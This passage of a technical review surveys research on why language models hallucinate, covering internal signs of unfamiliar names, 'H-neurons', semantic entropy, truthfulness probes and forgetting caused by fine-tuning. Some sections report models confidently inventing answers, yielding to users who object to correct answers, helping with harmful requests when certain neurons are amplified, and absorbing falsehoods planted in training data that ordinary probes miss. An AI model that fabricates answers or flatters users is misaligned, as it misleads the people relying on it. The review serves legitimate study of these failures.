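Associated hallucinations and correct answers had similar internal representations. In Llama, the vectors for the person's name were about equally long in both cases, which suggests that the early layers had enriched the name equally. The name vectors were up to 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25, the vectors at the final position varied widely between questions for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (identical directions would score 1), compared with about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. Associated hallucinations overlapped almost completely with correct answers, while unassociated hallucinations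 formed a separate cluster.

Some of this similarity follows from the labeling. Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated hallucinations if they depended on attention to the name, so the greater flow of information from the name in those cases is expected. But corrupting the vectors for the name, or those at the final position, also affected associated hallucinations and correct answers similarly, and the labeling did not use these tests.

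The proportions depend on how popular the people in the questions are. Among those with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. Among those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up almost three in ten errors. The threshold is also strict. It is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it too, and some errors that draw on learned associations probably count as unassociated.

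Conversely, an answer can depend on a person's name even when the model has no stored fact about that person. A model that knows nothing about a woman with a Japanese name might still guess a Japanese name for her father. Blocking attention to her name would change the guess, so the guess could be counted as associated.

The researchers found a similar split when they sampled five answers to each of a few hundred questions and scored how well the answers agreed. In Llama, a correct answer was more consistent than an unassociated hallucination in 84% of pairs, but more consistent than an associated one in only 62% (chance is 50%). Associated hallucinations therefore tend to recur when a question is repeated, as a stored falsehood would, but the researchers did not reword the questions or ask the models to reason from their answers.

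### A stored claim or a stored association?

Cheang and colleagues illustrate associated hallucinations with a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model might have stored the false claim that Chicago is his birthplace, in which case it should give Chicago however someone asks, and infer that he was born in Illinois. Or it might have stored only a strong link between Obama and Chicago, where he lived and worked for many years. That link is accurate, and it leads to a falsehood only when a question about his birth fails to bring out Honolulu more strongly. Cheang and colleagues' test, which blocks attention to his name, would change the answer in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

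Asking a model for the relevant fact separately can show whether it has stored a falsehood. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" should lead a model to choose Enrico Fermi over Albert Einstein, but the words "special relativity" are strongly associated with Einstein. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately, so it had not stored a false claim about either scientist.

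The same happens with everyday choices. Many models advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away because they associate short distances with walking, although the car has to get there too. On 500 questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues also prove that models follow the more frequent association, but the proof depends mostly on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates. The behavioral results are therefore better evidence.

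Even when training text states a false claim, a model may retain only part of it. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The posts made up 1.76% of the extra training text. Afterward, 15 of the model's 36 accounts of the fires mentioned arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

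In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the false number but described charges instead of arrests never led to such claims. The models had learned the link between the fires and arson arrests separately from the figure, rather than simply storing the posts' sentences. The link also depended on the task, appearing in seven of nine public briefings but only eight of the 27 other accounts.

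The implanted facts show that models can store a false claim in the full sense, and outdated facts are probably the most common natural example. But most of the evidence about ordinary hallucinations suggests that they come from associations that produce a falsehood only in some contexts. Many of these associations are true or useful, which makes them hard to remove. A model that lost its link between Obama and Chicago might stop giving Chicago as his birthplace, but it would also lose the correct answer about where his political career began.

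## Does a model carry an internal sign that it does not know?

A model that has learned nothing about a person could avoid an error by declining to answer, but only if its internal activity is different for that person than for people it has learned about. Researchers have found such differences, which could help distinguish guesses from stored false facts, because a guess about an unfamiliar subject should come with some sign that knowledge is missing, while a stored false fact should look like any other fact.

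### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked the open model Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They left out the names in between.

They then examined the residual stream at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a vector as the sum of a few components from a dictionary of many thousands. Each component is a fixed direction, and many respond to one recognizable property of the text. For each component, the researchers calculated:

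*separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it*

Swapping the two shares gives the score for detecting known names. To find a general signal, the researchers took each component's lowest score across the four types of name and picked the component for which it was highest. The best components were in the middle layers. One responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the altered names Michael Joordan, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

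The researchers found these directions in the base model, then tested them in the chat version, whose training included declining questions. When they added the "unknown" direction to the residual stream, the smaller Gemma 2 model (2 billion weights) declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It even declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the same direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, which it normally declined.

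So chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. The signal also affects recall. The attention heads that extract facts attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to a known name.

However, the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream's own vector, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The signal also has little influence on what the model writes about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked the small Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still favored "yes".

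### The default refusal circuit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a related signal produces refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how features, components much like those in Gemma, activate or suppress one another.

The model doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologized and declined to answer. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question, and the unfamiliar name strengthens them. Other features push the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

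The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which activate more general features for known names and known answers. The general features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model quite consistently said he plays chess.

When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the features for known names and answers, more weakly than Jordan's had, but enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers strongly inhibited those features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous author.

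Karpathy's case shows the weakness of a signal based on names. The signal mostly reflects whether the subject is familiar, not whether the model has learned the particular fact requested. A model that has learned about Karpathy's field but none of his papers will therefore answer when asked to name one, and what it has learned about the field makes the guess plausible. The error depends on what the model has learned about him, but the model need not have stored the false claim that he wrote that paper.

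The circuit is only part of the explanation. Most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Detecting an unknown name without declining

Such a signal helps only if the model uses it to decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked several models about people and projects of varying obscurity. Some models often declined when they did not recognize a name, while others always wrote a confident biography.

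A model's internal sign that it does not know something may not lead it to say so. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated invented places, such as Norlandia, from real ones. But that direction lowered the logits of words such as "fictional" and raised the logit of "The", which typically begins an invented answer. It was also a small part of the vector. The rest was typically about 12 times as large and mostly promoted copying the name from the question.

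Familiarity doesn't guarantee that the stored fact is right, either. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes asking the model in Arabic where the Eiffel Tower is. The model confidently answered Dubai, and steering with the recognition features worked on this wrong answer just as it did on correct ones.

### Fewer than one neuron in a thousand

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are more active when an answer is false. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers a feed-forward layer computes. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by how active the neuron is.

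The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining. For each neuron, they then measured:

*contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds ÷ length of the layer's total output*

They averaged this over the tokens that stated the answer, such as a name, and separately over the other tokens. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. The training penalized the total size of the classifier's weights, which pushed most of them to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the H-neurons. They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons in the six models tested. Gemma 3 4B, for example, had roughly 35 out of 348,160.

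The table compares classifiers that used H-neurons with classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Chance is 50%.

| Model | General trivia: random → H-neurons | Biomedical questions: random → H-neurons | Invented subjects: random → H-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% → 76.9% | 56.0% → 71.0% | 56.9% → 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% → 83.6% | 61.8% → 72.0% | 58.2% → 95.9% |
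| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% → 70.1% | 52.9% → 66.0% | 50.6% → 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% → 82.7% | 66.9% → 74.3% | 69.6% → 96.7% |

H-neurons did better everywhere except in Llama 3.1 8B on invented subjects, where they did worse than chance. Random neurons usually beat chance too, which suggests that many other neurons carry some of the signal.

The classifiers also worked on the base versions of all six models, and chat training had changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Both findings fit the theory that guessing begins in pretraining.

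### False facts or a habit of complying?

Gao and colleagues tested what the H-neurons do by multiplying their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Raising the activity generally made the models more willing to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading information in the prompt, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. Lowering it generally had the opposite effect. If the neurons held false facts, changing their activity should have mainly affected factual answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is untrue or unsafe.

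This is evidence for a habit rather than stored falsehoods, because a false fact about Marie Curie, for example, would not make a model more willing to help build a weapon. But the effects were uneven, with some models complying less at intermediate settings. The researchers also accept that such strong amplification may push a model's activity outside its normal range. The four tests did not measure whether suppressing the neurons reduces ordinary factual errors.

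In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected hallucination neurons (H-neurons) for each of six subject areas in three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Setting these neurons' activity to zero changed the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### Prediction, causal effect and location

The most thorough re-examination so far is *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. It examines separately whether the neurons predict errors, whether changing them changes the answers, and whether the signal is in these neurons in particular. Neurons could predict errors without causing them, just as a car's fuel gauge predicts when the car will stop but doesn't make it stop. And even if suppressing these neurons does change the answers,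 suppressing others might do the same.

The neurons predict errors. Cavus and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect). In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on real search queries.

The causal effect was small. Suppressing nine H-neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The drop is statistically significant, but suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should raise accuracy. One possible reason for the drop is that the researchers' grading rules counted refusals as wrong, so a model that complied less might decline more often and lose points. Suppression may also have damaged the model more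 generally, which the researchers did not test.

The claim about location failed. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection, so the choice between correlated neurons is partly arbitrary. Suppose two neurons are almost always active together. The penalty used to select H-neurons adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, so a weight of 1 on one neuron gives the same penalty as 0.5 on each, and which neuron stays depends on small accidents in the data. With a penalty on squared weights, splitting the weight lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. When the researchers switched to that penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons still ranked near the top.

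Repeating the selection on resampled data also gave different sets of neurons. The average overlap between two selections ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. Overlap here is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The average for trivia was 0.47, at which two selections of ten neurons would share about six. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets of questions.

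Even so, a classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, so different small sets of neurons can evidently pick up the same broad signal. But when Vaddi and Vaddi trained detectors on tasks as different as trivia, legal cases, moral judgments and finding flaws in code, the average AUROC was 0.78 within a subject and 0.56 across subjects, and some detectors did worse than chance. Several of these tasks ask the model to classify a text rather than recall a fact, so the signal that failed to carry over may be a sign of error in general rather than of missing knowledge. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports a similar weakness in detectors that read a model's internal representations.

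### Disagreement between answers

Another way to detect a guess needs no access to neurons. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a test for confabulations the following year. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. Then:

*semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers with a meaning × log₂ of that share)*

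Grouping by meaning counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer even though the texts differ. High semantic entropy is a sign that the model is guessing. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, about 0.97 if six say that the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C and four say KRAS G12D, and 3.3 if the model gives ten different birthdays for the same person.

The main practical drawback is the computation needed to generate many answers. In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity. According to Vaddi and Vaddi, these probes detect hallucinations about as well as sampling does but require only one run of the model.

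Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are true, so a wrong answer that the model gives every time scores 0. Many of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found in tuned models recur in this way. The probes need less compute, but they miss the same errors because they learn to predict disagreement between answers rather than falsehood.

### Two sources of a truthfulness signal

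Other probes learn directly from answers labeled true or false. They work fairly well, but their success doesn't show what they detect. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated this using 12 models and four sets of questions.

The researchers blocked attention from later tokens to the key words in a question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" when the question asked for the capital of South Carolina. If this changed the probe's output for the answer, they called the signal question-anchored, because the probe had relied on information passing from the question to the answer. Otherwise, they called it answer-anchored.

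They then ran the model on its answer alone, without the question. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored cases but barely for answer-anchored ones. Some of this difference is expected, because the first test defined the two groups by their sensitivity to the question. But replacing the subject of the question with a different one also changed the probe's classification much more often in question-anchored cases.

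Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular subjects, and answer-anchored cases obscure ones. The models' answers were more accurate in the question-anchored cases. This makes sense if a model links the answer to the question only when it has learned the fact, so that otherwise the probe can use only the answer. A probe that gives the same result without information from the question can't be measuring whether the answer is right for that question. It may be detecting that the answer resembles what the model writes when it guesses.

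So a probe can detect an error about an obscure person without finding any hidden knowledge of the right answer. It can still be useful. In Llama 3 8B, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.89 across the four sets of questions, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.50 to 0.56. Adjusting the model's attention to the question according to the type of signal raised the probe's scores to between 0.79 and 0.94.

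### What the output layer loses

Probes can outperform a model's stated confidence because the model's last calculation step discards information. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to memorize five-digit codes for 1,600 made-up identifiers. When asked for the codes of identifiers it had never seen, the model invented codes, often with high confidence.

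The researchers expected the final internal vector to settle near a particular point for each memorized fact, and to land farther from all these points when the model had memorized nothing. They averaged the vectors for each fact over several wordings and measured:

*margin = distance from the current vector to the nearest memorized fact's average vector*

Before the first digit, the margin was below 32 for memorized codes and above 104 for invented ones, so a threshold between the two separated them perfectly. The entropy of the model's output probabilities was a less reliable sign because about 13% of the invented codes had almost no entropy. Catching every invented code by entropy would have meant rejecting 99.5% of the correct answers.

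Without extra training, the margin had an AUROC of 1.00 on 196 ordinary factual questions, compared with 0.62 for output entropy. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the figures were 0.86 and 0.66.

The matrix that turns the final vector into logits has to rank tokens, and nothing requires it to preserve the distance from a known fact. A large gap between the top two logits looks the same whether it comes from a memory or a guess. Liang and colleagues found that the share of errors with almost no output entropy depends on this gap:

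*share of errors that are confident = exp(−c ÷ average gap between the top two logits)*

With the study's value of about 5.9 for *c*, an average gap of 3 would make 14% of errors confident, and a gap of 6 would make 37% confident. Across 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion weights, larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were confident. Confident errors rose from under 0.5% of answers in the smallest models to about 18% at 14 billion weights. The study did not cover frontier models.

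The margin is hard to use in practice because it requires average vectors for the facts a model has memorized, and nobody has a complete list of those facts for a chatbot. It also works poorly when the prompt contradicts a memorized fact, because the error then comes from competition between the model's memory and the prompt, not from a missing fact.

### Errors that look like memories

All these signals are best at detecting missing knowledge, partly because of how researchers train them. Gao and colleagues selected H-neurons using questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, and Liang and colleagues used identifiers that the model had never seen. A detector trained on such cases may learn to recognize unfamiliarity and miss errors about familiar subjects.

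The associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues identified are errors of that kind, with internal activity that largely overlaps with that for correct answers. To see whether these errors share some other pattern, the researchers trained a model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced them while still answering 1,000 questions it got right. The model then declined only 33% of new questions that produced associated hallucinations. If these errors had a common internal sign, the model should have learned to refuse when that sign was present.

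A stored falsehood should be even harder to detect. If a model has memorized that cakes bake at 450°F, the subject is familiar, repeated answers agree, and the final vector should lie close to a memorized point, even though that point represents something false. Slocum and colleagues' results support this prediction, since an ordinary probe classified most of their implanted false facts as true. The stricter probe that caught many of them was trained on other implanted falsehoods. To train a similar probe on natural falsehoods, someone would first need to know which of the model's beliefs were false.

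## Does fine-tuning on new facts teach guessing or damage old facts?

Fine-tuning can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, traced this to training examples containing facts the model doesn't know. They asked Google's PaLM 2 each question using ten different prompts, and collected 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones for each question. They called a fact highly known if every greedy answer was right, and unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

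The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It did best on test questions after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Until then the unknown facts did almost no harm. As the model went on to learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line:

*test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)*

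When half the examples were unknown facts, learning them all lowered accuracy by about 4 points. When all the examples were unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. For example, learning where places are could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of giving answers that its knowledge didn't support.

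### Three explanations

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared this explanation with two others. All three could be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Every example requires an answer, so the model learns to answer with or without knowledge | All unknown facts do similar damage |
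| Capacity | The weights run out of room, and new facts displace old ones | Damage is widespread and grows with the number of new facts |
| Interference | New facts change weights that similar old facts also use | Damage depends on how closely new facts resemble old ones |

### Seeing new facts or learning them

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They kept other highly known facts out of training to test for forgetting. Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% in the first passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained the model only on known facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights scored 11 to 12 points lower after training that included unknown facts than after training on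 known facts alone.

The researchers also froze parts of the small model, which means that training could not change those weights.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in training | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

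When only the attention parameters were trainable, the model learned the answer format but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot little. It trained on the same 8,000 unknown questions and required answers, so exposure to them is not enough to cause the damage.

This result doesn't show that facts are stored only in feed-forward layers. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to restrict training to one matrix in each attention block. In the small model, the number of new facts learned predicted forgetting, regardless of which weights the model used to learn them.

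### Names that resemble real places

To separate the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases, they asked the model which country each place is in, and it learned all the new facts.

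Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points when the new facts used name-like places, but by only about 4 when they used random identifiers. A shortage of capacity should have caused similar damage in both cases. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also reports that forgetting depends on how training adjusts the weights, even when a model has enough capacity.

The researchers then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's vectors for these names and for real cities. They then created 10,000 new facts using each version of the names.

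| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Changing the answers made little difference. Whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random codes, fine-tuning on a million name-like places lowered the score by 38 to 41 points, while fine-tuning on a million identifiers lowered it by 4.

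These results are strong evidence for interference, but they don't rule out that fine-tuning also teaches guessing. The tests cover only facts the model already knew, where a habit of always answering does no harm by itself. They don't measure whether fine-tuning also makes the model answer more questions about things it doesn't know.

In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right, and longer training no longer lowered that accuracy. But the replacement removed both the new facts and the examples of answering without knowledge, so the experiment can't show which had caused the damage.

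### Why similarity causes forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the logit of "Greece" for Bergadena, and also for every subject with a similar vector, including Milan. One new fact rarely matters. Thousands of them push Milan toward many different countries, and although these pushes partly cancel, the remainder grows:

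*typical disturbance to an old fact ∝ learning rate × √(number of new facts × average squared similarity)*

The disturbance doubles if the number of new facts quadruples or the similarity doubles. The model gets Milan's country wrong once the disturbance exceeds Italy's lead over the strongest rival answer. Facts whose correct answer has a small lead should therefore be the easiest to lose. In the main experiment, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% on facts that the model had recalled less reliably, a bigger drop than on highly known facts.

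The formula predicts which facts do more damage, but not how much more. Given the measured similarities, it implies that a million identifiers should damage old facts about as much as 400,000 name-like places, but they did less damage than 10,000 name-like places. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts the order.

### Self-distillation

One way to protect old facts is to include them in the fine-tuning data. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on pairs of standard gene-function terms and their identifiers. The model lost 24 of the 43 pairs it had known, but pairs included in the training were 90% less likely to be lost than pairs left out. However, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the original training data may be unavailable.

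Self-distillation uses an earlier copy of the model instead. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model itself, the student, on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities:

*total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × distillation loss*

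*distillation loss = τ² × average over tokens of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)*

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is a temperature applied to both sets of probabilities. The researchers used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

A student model can learn a new fact even while it is trained to match a teacher that gives the correct answer a low probability. Suppose the teacher gives Bergadena a 60% chance of being in Turkey and a 2% chance of being in Greece, and the training answer is Greece. If λ and τ are both 1, the total loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the training answer and the teacher's, which gives Greece 51% and Turkey 30%. Greece is now the student's most likely answer, but the student changes much less than if training had pushed Greece toward 100%.

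The student learned 93.4% of the new facts, almost as many as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on held-out facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak. Methods that limited changes to the weights, rather than to the output probabilities, reached only 80% to 83%.

The penalty seems to work by preserving the model's relative preferences among plausible answers. In the test with 10,000 name-like places, applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens cut the loss from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. Self-distillation also kept the internal vectors for real places about as stable as when the model learned random identifiers.

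### Ordinary instruction data

Fine-tuning data for a chatbot rarely consists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that mention facts only in passing. They used another model to judge how often the answers to 200 instructions were better than reference answers.

| Training | Answers preferred | Final factual accuracy | Change from the best accuracy in any run |
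|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

Both remedies preserved facts, though training only attention improved the answers less. The test had only 229 factual questions, and the difference in preferred answers between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning is within the usual variation between runs. Ordinary fine-tuning reached the highest factual accuracy, 86.9%, after three passes, and then its accuracy fell. Stopping early would therefore also have protected the facts, but the researchers chose the fourth pass because it gave better answers.

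### Wording and attention

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on new facts mostly damaged recall of old facts of the same type. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study, and taught a model about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these types of fact. When the birth-year questions were about people the model had never seen, its accuracy on birth years it had already learned was 25%, compared with 55% when all the questions were about known facts. Accuracy on the other three types of fact fell by only 1 to 3 points.

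Damage spread mainly through shared wording. After the model learned new facts through one kind of reasoning question, accuracy fell by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd. It fell by only 7% on reworded questions with the same meaning.

This is consistent with the experiment that used invented places. Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed the names, while Dang and colleagues changed the wording and kept the same kind of name. If the model looks up a fact using the whole question, both the wording and the name should matter.

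The two teams disagree more about the mechanism. Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts weakened attention to the person's name, and that a penalty on changes to the attention layers' output reduced the damage. But on real-world questions, the penalty reduced errors even though attention to the name fell further, so weaker attention can't be the whole explanation. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar collapse in a small transformer, although its attention patterns changed little. They also reproduced the collapse in a network without attention, and concluded that the new facts had mainly corrupted memories in the feed-forward layers.

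### Are the old facts hidden or erased?

A fact that no longer appears in a model's answers may still be in its weights. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then used known facts for the last 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order helped less. Accuracy also recovered substantially for kinds of fact that were missing from the final batch, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

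Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separated two processes. They taught a transformer facts about two groups of invented people, drawing each group's answers from a separate list, such as a different set of cities. They then trained it on new people whose answers came from the second list. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

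The collapse came from a shift that all the old facts shared. Early in training, the model improved fastest by favoring every answer on the second list, whoever the question was about. This hid the first group's answers without erasing the differences between them. When the researchers subtracted the average change in logits, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline, which came from separate changes to each fact.

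They found the same collapse in OLMo 2, a language model with 1 billion weights. Removing the largest component of each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, but removing a random component of the same size didn't.

Teaching a model even a few new facts can make old ones inaccessible. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-weight model twenty invented facts one after another by repeating each statement. Afterward, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. For facts on which it failed every question, the original statement still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it gained when the model learned it. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. Training on varied examples of each fact raised accuracy to 46%. But the researchers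 did not show that the model could still recall the lost facts, and the repeated statements may have done more damage simply because they changed the weights more.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning suppresses old behavior quickly but degrades the internal representations behind it only after much longer training. Much of the early damage is therefore a failure to recall facts the model still stores, although prolonged training can cause the facts themselves to be lost.

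Damage to old facts is also different from learning a falsehood. If a model starts placing Milan in Greece after learning about Bergadena, it didn't learn that claim from any training text. The error arises because facts share weights, which is also why editing a single fact can have side effects.

### Errors that fine-tuning did not cause

In this work, a hallucination means a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so errors already present after pretraining don't count. Interference during fine-tuning can't explain why a model invents Adam Kalai's birthday if it never learned the date, or why it repeats a misconception from its pretraining text.

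Zucchet and colleagues found that confident errors about people absent from the training data appeared during pretraining, as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals. Self-distillation is unlikely to remove these errors because it keeps the student close to a teacher that has only just begun fine-tuning, which should preserve the teacher's guesses and false beliefs along with its knowledge.

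## Can editing the weights correct a hallucination?

Fine-tuning a model on thousands of new facts can disturb thousands of old ones. Knowledge editing tries to avoid this by making a small, calculated change to the weights that alters what the model says about one chosen fact. If a model names the wrong person as OpenAI's chief scientist, an edit should correct that answer without changing anything else. The best-known methods are based on the ideas that recalling a fact depends on particular layers and that a feed-forward layer works as a memory with entries that can be rewritten.

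### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find which internal vectors a model needs to recall a fact. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
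3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put one saved vector back in its place, then let the model carry on.

*indirect effect = probability of the right answer with one vector restored − probability with noise alone*

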